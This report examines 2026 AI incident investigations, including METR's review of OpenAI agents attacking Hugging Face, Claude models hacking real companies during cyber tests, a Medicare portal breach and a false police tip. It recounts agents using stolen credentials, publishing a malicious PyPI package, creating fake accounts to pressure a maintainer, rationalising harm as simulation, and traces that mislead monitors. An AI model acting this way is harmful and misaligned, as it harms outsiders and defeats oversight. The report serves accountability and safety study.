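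OpenAI could also redact anything in the report that was not already public. For example, it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The report begins with a redaction statement, a note on what a company removed and whether it matters. In it, METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report explicitly says so.

### Analysis by unreliable AI agents

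Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents produced well over 1,000 pages. The team checked what it could but had to accept much of the rest unchecked. The team caught several errors, some only after a while. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when making an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

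The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. For example, during the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR fears that other summaries were also too charitable, or exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

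Selection still affected the findings, even with nearly complete data. OpenAI chose the transcripts, and then AI agents chose most of the passages that people read. Errors in these choices could matter less for the coverage estimate, where the analysis agents had to find the author of a specific message, than for accounts of what the attacking agents were trying to do.

METR judged that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that without AI the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Both points seem right. With more time, people could have done more checks, and the team might have caught some errors by giving part of the work to another company's model, which would be less likely to overlook the same things as Sol.

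### Was the investigation independent?

METR also says in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. It writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during the drafting, editing and redaction of the report. METR stands by its claims and conclusions, but readers cannot tell which decisions were affected or what the report would otherwise have contained.

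Some critics argued online that the investigation should not count as independent. They objected to the small team, the narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact. They also pointed out that OpenAI could decline to invite METR back if it disliked the result. In their view, OpenAI was getting credit for openness while deciding what outsiders could examine. Some called for investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has.

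METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. It says that involving outsiders early is very valuable, and that OpenAI answered questions openly and shared more data when asked. OpenAI did all of this voluntarily, and Platformer notes that the law did not require it to publish this level of detail.

The report gives some support to METR's side. It contradicts OpenAI's first account of the motive and describes in detail how hundreds of the company's agents went out of control, findings that a company is unlikely to want from a friendly review. As with the review that Cruise commissioned, the unflattering findings deserve more confidence than the flattering ones. OpenAI also ran the larger tracing test itself, learned that its set was missing about 70% of the messages about the attack, and then supplied most of what was missing.

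But OpenAI could have stopped after the second visit, as a company with more to hide might have done, and no one could have made it continue. The critics are also right about scope, since even a flawless study of 7 to 13 July could not have established what agents did inside OpenAI on 19 July. Their objection to the redactions is weaker, because METR marked where important ones occurred. The pressure that METR described in its footnote is harder to allow for, because nothing in the text shows whether or where it had an effect.

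### A fourth incident at Anthropic

Internal searches can miss transcripts too. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One of those transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January.

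Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic had no apparent reason to hide the fourth incident after disclosing three like it, and it reported the mistake itself. Still, its first count was too low because it had searched the wrong set of transcripts, and it noticed only when it had to prepare the evidence for someone else. The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic missed a fifth incident of this kind, though the search relied on an AI model to judge the flagged transcripts, as METR's investigation had.

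### What METR saw that the public did not

METR also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the risk that the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic released a redacted version in August 2026, but METR read a fuller internal version, so its reviews give outsiders some idea of how the withheld material differed from the published text.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto their October review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version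 led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

METR had much more access for its November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

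This time Anthropic did make redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

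Unlike the reporters who watched Cruise's shortened video, readers of the November assessment know that something important is missing, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator might have reached a noticeably different figure from the same material.

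The redactions are weak evidence about whether the hidden material would make Anthropic look good or bad. Publishing it could make Anthropic lose its lead over competitors, and could also be bad for the public if it helped other companies build powerful AI faster. Anthropic would have had these reasons to redact whether or not METR's conclusions were favourable.

Competition less easily explains a difference in wording between the public and private versions of the risk report. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up in Anthropic's research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible.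 But a company whose research had sped up by a factor of only 1.2 could have written the same sentence. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public wording would have had little reason to suspect that Anthropic might be so close to the threshold.

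Not everyone trusts METR to interpret evidence that the public cannot see. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argued that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

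METR's reviews of Anthropic, published after that essay, are some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested and disputed the company's description of its own speed-up. But the reviews do not refute SE Gyges's point about authority. When Anthropic withheld the best evidence in November, METR could tell readers that it was missing but could not publish it.

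## The AI system's own explanation of what it did

A transcript records what an agent did. To explain why the agent did it, people often quote the AI system itself. Anthropic did this in its July 2026 account of the first three Claude intrusions, writing that the models had believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic regretted relying on what the models said.

People quote three kinds of text to explain why an AI system acted as it did. The first is the reasoning trace, which the model writes while it works, before it acts. The second is a company's summary of that trace, which includes the summarizer's interpretation. The third is the answer the system gives when someone later asks it to explain itself. Any of these can be authentic and still give the wrong motive.

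### Asking the system afterwards

An explanation given afterward is usually the weakest of these. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer asks why, and the agent replies that it misread an instruction. In the same conversation, the model can reread what it did, much as the customer can, but it may have no record of the processing that led to the deletion. In a new conversation, it may not have the transcript either. It will still give a plausible account, because it was trained to produce plausible replies. The agent might well give this answer whether or not it had misread anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 to 1.

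People sometimes ask a model about things it never had access to. If someone asks a chatbot why its owner suspended it last night, it can only guess unless the reason is in its context, and it may guess differently each time.

The wording of the question also affects the model's explanation, as Anthropic found when it investigated the intrusions. Its researchers cut each transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and collected many answers. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. Asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model said every time that its actions were not permitted.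 The same run could therefore be reported as a case of a model that thought it had permission or of one that confessed, depending on which questions were asked.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers. The share rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

These were favourable conditions, since the model's earlier actions were still in its context and the researchers could vary the wording and count the results. Anthropic says it trusts traces and follow-up answers more than its newer methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is defensible when researchers have hundreds of answers to varied questions and can learn from how the answers differ, but it does not justify trusting one answer in a screenshot, which may also omit the messages that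 prompted it.

### Does the trace give the real reason?

A trace has a clear advantage over a later explanation because the model writes it before acting, so it can influence the action. Anthropic tested this by replaying a run in which an internal research model was attacking a real company. The model backed off in every replay when the researchers began its trace with a statement that the environment was real, but never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

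But a model can leave out of its trace something that influenced it. Researchers can test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether a model that the hint influenced mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the results for 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Of 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model:

- 55.4% mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer shown to the user
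- 0.5% mentioned it only in the answer
- 11.8% mentioned it in neither

In the remaining third or so, the hint appeared in both the trace and the answer. Reading the trace therefore reveals far more than reading the answer alone, but in about one in eight cases where the hint influenced the answer, it appeared in neither. The results also varied widely between models and types of hint. An error rate measured on hinted questions does not apply directly to an agent that has been hacking for 20 hours.

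A model can also write reasoning that it would reject if it encountered it elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which models assessed, in a separate session, reasoning they had written that contained confirmed logical errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its flawed answers, but it also flagged 40 of the 56 answers in which people had not confirmed an error. A model that flags answers this often would catch many real errors even if it had not known about them when writing, so the result does not show that Claude knew its reasoning was wrong at the time.

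Traces may also be becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the properties that let people or software catch a model misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at omitting particular content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models omit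 things unprompted.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its trace, the model may learn to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise traces.

### "Closer to a harness and operational failure"

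Anthropic published its first account of the intrusions a week after it started looking for them. In each case, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its test. According to the paper, the false instruction led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

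Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate intrusion. It found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the simulated target to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it looked for a phone number to register one and for money to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

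Anthropic disclosed the awkward parts of the trace. It reported that Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and had then "convinced itself" it was in a simulation. It also said that the model's behaviour was less than ideal. But the same account stated as fact that the model "believed the package registry it was using to be part of the simulation", when the trace shows only that the model wrote this.

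Other writers repeated that wording. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, used a caption stating that the models "believed they were operating inside simulated environments". McKerchar put the same idea in the title of a post for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, was more careful and attributed the description "containment failure" to Anthropic.

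In the first account, Anthropic also found some reassurance in the internal research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. But it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, for up to ten further actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. Although the trace accurately recorded what the model did, a single run could not show what it would usually do.

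### What Anthropic found when it tested the explanation

By late August, Anthropic had already described two alignment problems alongside the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had not established whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now believed that Mythos 5 and the internal model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that the models had been reckless. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

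Several methods contributed to this conclusion. The table gives the main results for Mythos 5.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | The model treated 72% of the results of its actions as simulated and clearly labelled 1% as real | A model does not write down everything that influences it |
| Showing the same results, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79% to come from real systems | A good simulation may look real too |
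| Asking follow-up questions | Admissions of possible harm peaked at about 88% just after the model chose its plan, and were near zero by the time it published the package | Answers depend on the wording |
| Replaying the run with added signs that the internet was real | Just before it committed to the plan, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before | Edited scenes may not match the original, and each replay inherits the model's earlier actions |
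| Reading the model's internal activity | In 19% of the actions where it called the environment simulated, a tool found a signal for "this is real" | The tool can invent explanations |

The replays are the strongest evidence against the first account. If the belief in a simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Adding signs that the environment was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had little effect on its behavior. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

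The belief did matter, however. Ambiguous signs had not changed Mythos 5's behaviour, but when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Another experiment found an influence that a model would be unlikely to mention if asked why it acted. The researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gave it a kind of momentum, which may also have biased how it interpreted new evidence.

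### Was the belief sincere?

The traces and tests leave three possible explanations. Mythos 5 may have reasonably concluded that it was in a simulation, reached that conclusion through biased reasoning, or written that it was in a simulation without believing it.

The case for the first explanation is stronger than Anthropic's September assessment might suggest. Test designers deliberately make simulated networks realistic, and many of the environments used to train Claude are simulations. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 environments a model encounters are simulated, and it sees evidence that is 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. It should still put the chance that the internet is real at only about 9%. The fresh copies that judged 79% of the results to be real did not have the instructions and history that pointed the other way, so the original run could have differed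 from them partly because it used that context soundly.

Mythos 5's written reasons were often poor. It treated system clocks showing the year 2026 as proof that someone had staged the environment, when it really was 2026. It took the security scanners that installed its package for scripted actors. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, though the internal research model did. These failures make it unlikely that Mythos 5 made a careful, reasonable mistake.

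Telling biased reasoning from insincerity is much harder. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Signals in its internal activity weakly suggest hidden doubts, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive and offers an innocent explanation for some. For example, a tool might describe a model as "building a justification for continuing" simply because the model is writing an argument for continuing.

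Anthropic also points to contradictory answers. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. Across such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of a belief. A person can honestly change an estimate on reflection, but the researchers had given the model no new evidence about the target, only an incentive to give a lower number.

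People can judge much of the conduct without settling this question. A 5% chance that an action would attack a stranger's computer is reason enough not to take it, so Mythos 5 was reckless even by its own estimate. The first account treated the model's belief as largely explaining the behaviour, but even a sincere belief would have excused only part of it.

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a separate incident, where nobody had misconfigured the network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access for a hacking test in July 2026, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says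 this caused no real-world harm.

AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

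### Checking a trace against the actions

Anthropic's tests of its monitoring software show how a trace can mislead. One monitor, an AI model, reads transcripts afterwards and flags sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged about half of the actions in the PyPI run when Mythos 5's trace was removed, but only about 1% when the trace was included. The trace's repeated references to a simulation had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted, which is much the same mistake as in the first account.

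Investigators should still read traces. The same monitor would have flagged the internal research model's attack, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm, since its actions alone looked too much like an ordinary exercise. Without Mythos 5's trace, nobody would know that it wrote of PyPI's defences against bots, "smells like the REAL internet", and argued itself out of that idea one action later. Like a company's unflattering findings about itself, that remark deserves more weight than the model's claims to be in a simulation, which help to excuse the attack.

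One trace that held up when researchers tested it came from Opus 4.7. The model wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but it treated the site as part of the exercise. If the trace was an accurate guide to the model's behaviour, more proof that the company behind the site was real should have made little difference, and a clear sign that the model lacked permission should have made a large one. Both predictions were correct. In replays, the model acted against the site 69% of the time with no changes, and 67% of the time after the researchers added a registration record for a long-established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read data. A forceful note in the instructions reduced it to zero.

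The trace therefore gave the researchers an explanation to test, and the tests supported it for Opus 4.7 but undermined it for Mythos 5. Outsiders without access to the model cannot run such replays, but with a full transcript they can compare what a model wrote with what it did. They can ask, for instance, why a model that took its surroundings for a sealed exercise was searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can make that comparison for the PyPI attack. In July it said it could not yet release the others, to protect the organisations affected. For those incidents, the public has to rely on the quotations Anthropic selected and its summaries of what the models wrote.

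## Late disclosure, first accounts and corrections

Anthropic published its first account of the Claude intrusions about a week after it began looking for them, and corrected it six weeks later. In three other incidents of 2026, outsiders waited much longer to hear anything. Separating four moments helps show where the time went: when an incident happens, when the developer detects it, when someone tells the people affected or a regulator, and when the public finds out. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) compares such moments to separate clocks.

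If a developer takes a long time to detect an incident, it usually was not monitoring its models closely enough. Any delay after that is the developer's choice, though sometimes a defensible one. The public may learn of the incident even later, because the affected party can also have reasons to keep quiet.

| Clock | OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | Google's Gemini and three companies | Anthropic model and Philadelphia police |
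|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June (Australian time) | During an outside lab's test | 18 July |
| Developer detects it | By 12 August | No date given | 28 September |
| Affected party told | 10 September | No date given | 7 October |
| Public told | 23 September | September, after a delay of nearly two months | 9 October |

### Australia's Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI was training an experimental model to answer research questions from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model then found a way into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system.

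OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI waited another four weeks before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the notification, using almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament. At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

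Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September at the United Nations General Assembly, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported. The government was therefore responsible for part of the last delay, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They had some reason to wait at first, because an early announcement could have drawn attackers to a portal the agency was still securing.

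OpenAI's first account was unreliable even after a four-week wait. The email said the company's review had "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". In a public statement on 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, though it still had no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. The email may have honestly reported the review's findings so far, since "no evidence" can mean either that staff looked carefully and found nothing or that they had not looked carefully yet. But an agency that reads such a sentence has less reason to change its passwords and access keys that day.

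The public had even less information. Two days after Albanese's speech, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. Archived copies of the portal's code showed that the portal sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login. The files the agent had supposedly written to the server might have been charts that the portal generated automatically. A similar reconstruction of events had received more than 60,000 views on social media. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was unclear whether the agent had hacked anything in the normal sense.

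OpenAI's statement three days later answered much of this. The model had run commands on the server and retrieved internal files, which goes well beyond reading an open web page. The doubters may still have been right that getting in was easy, because OpenAI's email described a method that needed no private account or password. But Services Australia already knew from that email that the model could make the server carry out instructions. Publishing this would have changed the online debate about whether there had been a hack at all.

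OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it "should have handled our response better". *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and update them regularly (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

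### A false tip in Philadelphia

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He said the company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had. By then Anthropic had known for about a week that one of its models had sent false information to a police department, and the company had not yet told the police.

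Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The website flagged the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

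Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police made a statement before the company published its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. That phrase combines two failures, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine days to report it. Faster reporting could have removed only a small part of the delay. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 to report it. Nine days is arguably "a matter of days", as Orr had put it, but it was slow by his own standard.

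The spam filter kept the harm small this time. A plausible false tip that did reach detectives could waste their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and could do more damage the longer nobody withdrew it.

### The incidents that nobody announces

In the third case, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test that an outside lab was running. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They do not say when the three companies found out, so Google may have told them promptly. When an outside lab runs a test, it may detect a problem before the developer does, and it may be unclear which of them should report it.

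If the newspaper had not asked, outsiders might have continued to think that Gemini had a clean record. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of frontier models (the most capable models) to have disclosed such failures. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had no failures to disclose, and the Gemini case supported this warning. A ranking based on publicly known incidents may penalise the companies that looked hardest for them, as with carmakers' crash reports.

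Outsiders sometimes detect incidents themselves. On the day of Albanese's speech, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published an analysis, based partly on public web-scanning records, of agents probing other websites in May and June. The websites included those of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and a university library in New Mexico. OpenAI told Martin that much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating and that its wider review would take months.

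### What a correction leaves behind

Correcting a wrong first account does not always undo its effect. People can remember and accept the correction and still reason from the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

In 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published one of the standard demonstrations that people keep relying on information after it has been corrected. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that someone had carelessly stored cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near where the fire started. A later message corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. Participants then had to infer answers to questions such as what might have caused the explosions. Many who had read the correction still referred to the paint and gas. They did so about as often whether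 the correction came immediately after the false message or later in the story.

Further experiments by Johnson and Seifert suggested why. Mentioning paint and gas without linking them to the fire did not have the same effect, so the false information seems to persist because it explains something. Once readers learn that the closet was empty, they have no explanation for the explosions, so they go back to the one they had. When the correction also gave evidence of another cause, arson, readers relied on the false information much less.

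By 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky had combined 32 studies on correcting false information, with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of the false information, but the remaining effect was small, a correlation of about 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Corrections worked less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people had heard it repeatedly or if time had passed before the correction. They worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview or came from the source of the original claim.

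These two sets of findings seem to conflict on whether a quick correction helps. But in the 1994 experiments, even the later correction came within the same reading session, so they provide little evidence about corrections made after weeks of news coverage.

After an AI incident, the first account often comes from a source that people consider credible, such as the Tempe police chief who called the Uber crash unavoidable. News outlets then repeat the account, and both the source's credibility and the repetition make it harder to correct. Some corrections have taken the better form of replacing the first explanation with another, as the METR report on the Hugging Face attack did with OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive. The meta-analysis also suggests that Cruise would have been the best source of a correction to its "complete stop" statement, but Cruise decided not to issue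 one.

Laboratory studies may understate the problem in one respect, because they have every participant read the correction. Suppose 1,000 people read a false first account, 300 of them later see the correction, and 30 of those 300 still reason from the false claim. That leaves 730 people misled, 700 of whom never saw the correction. For most incidents, how many people see the correction probably matters more than how strongly those people hold on to the first account.

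### Early and incomplete, or late and fuller

These findings give companies and police a legitimate reason to wait, though its strength depends on who is delaying. A careful account released after a month may leave fewer false beliefs than a hasty one released the next day.

Early notice is nearly always better for the affected party. For at least four weeks, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server while the agency running the server did not, and someone else could have found and exploited it in that time. Services Australia did not need a finished report to start fixing the portal. Its staff could also check OpenAI's account against their own system, so a mistake in it was less likely to mislead them for long.

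The public usually can't check a first account, so a wrong one does more harm. But the worst early errors were conclusions that nobody needed to announce so soon. OpenAI could have disclosed the Hugging Face attack without naming a motive. The Tempe police could have released the Uber video without saying whether the driver could have stopped. Both announcements were right about the basic facts, that OpenAI's models were responsible and that the car had hit a pedestrian.

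Waiting also doesn't improve an account unless someone uses the time to check it. The later accounts of the Hugging Face, Claude and Uber incidents were better because investigators had gathered new evidence. OpenAI had four weeks before it wrote to Services Australia and still got the credentials wrong.

People also form judgments while they wait for an official account. In the Medicare case, people who had no logs built an explanation from archived code, and it spread for days before OpenAI gave more detail. Their reasoning was sensible given the evidence they had. A short official account of what the model had done, with a list of what remained unknown, could have spared them some of the guesswork, although it might also have contained errors.

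### What the law requires

In the United States, no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it unless the incident also involves something like a data breach, harm to consumers or an effect on investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The table compares the main rules, including two state laws that take effect in January 2027.

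| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 (from January 2027) | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | State authorities | Not automatically |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" with the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Not automatically |
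| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors in a public company | Four business days after the company decides that they do | Investors, through a public filing | Yes |
| US state data breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | The people affected, and sometimes regulators | Not always |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Incidents and near misses in which an agent escapes its operator's control | Voluntary | Three federal agencies | Not automatically |

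California's law also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined information about them. Confidentiality may lead companies to report more candidly, and some reports will contain details that would help attackers. But unless the office or the company corrects a false press release, the public could go on believing it even though the office knows what happened.

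The more immediate limit is what the state laws cover. KQED reported that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had died or been injured, the attack had not caused catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The New York and Illinois laws shorten California's 15-day deadline to 72 hours but define a reportable incident in much the same way. According to Fischer and Presta, no known escape by an AI agent has clearly met that definition. If these laws had applied, OpenAI's 29 days in the Medicare breach would have missed both deadlines, and Anthropic's nine days in the Philadelphia case would have met only California's.

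Even then, neither deadline would have shortened the longest delay, the 72 days a company took to notice a false tip, because both start at discovery. To shorten the whole wait, a faster reporting rule needs to come with some duty to monitor. And because the reports go to the state, a company could meet its deadline without informing the organisation its model had deceived or hacked, whether the police department or the health agency.

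Securities filings are public, but the rule that requires them is meant to protect investors. A break-in that matters a great deal to three small companies might barely affect the profits of the developer whose model carried it out. The deadline also starts only after the developer decides that the incident is important to investors, and the rule does not cover companies that do not sell shares to the public.

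### The EU and the new American guidance

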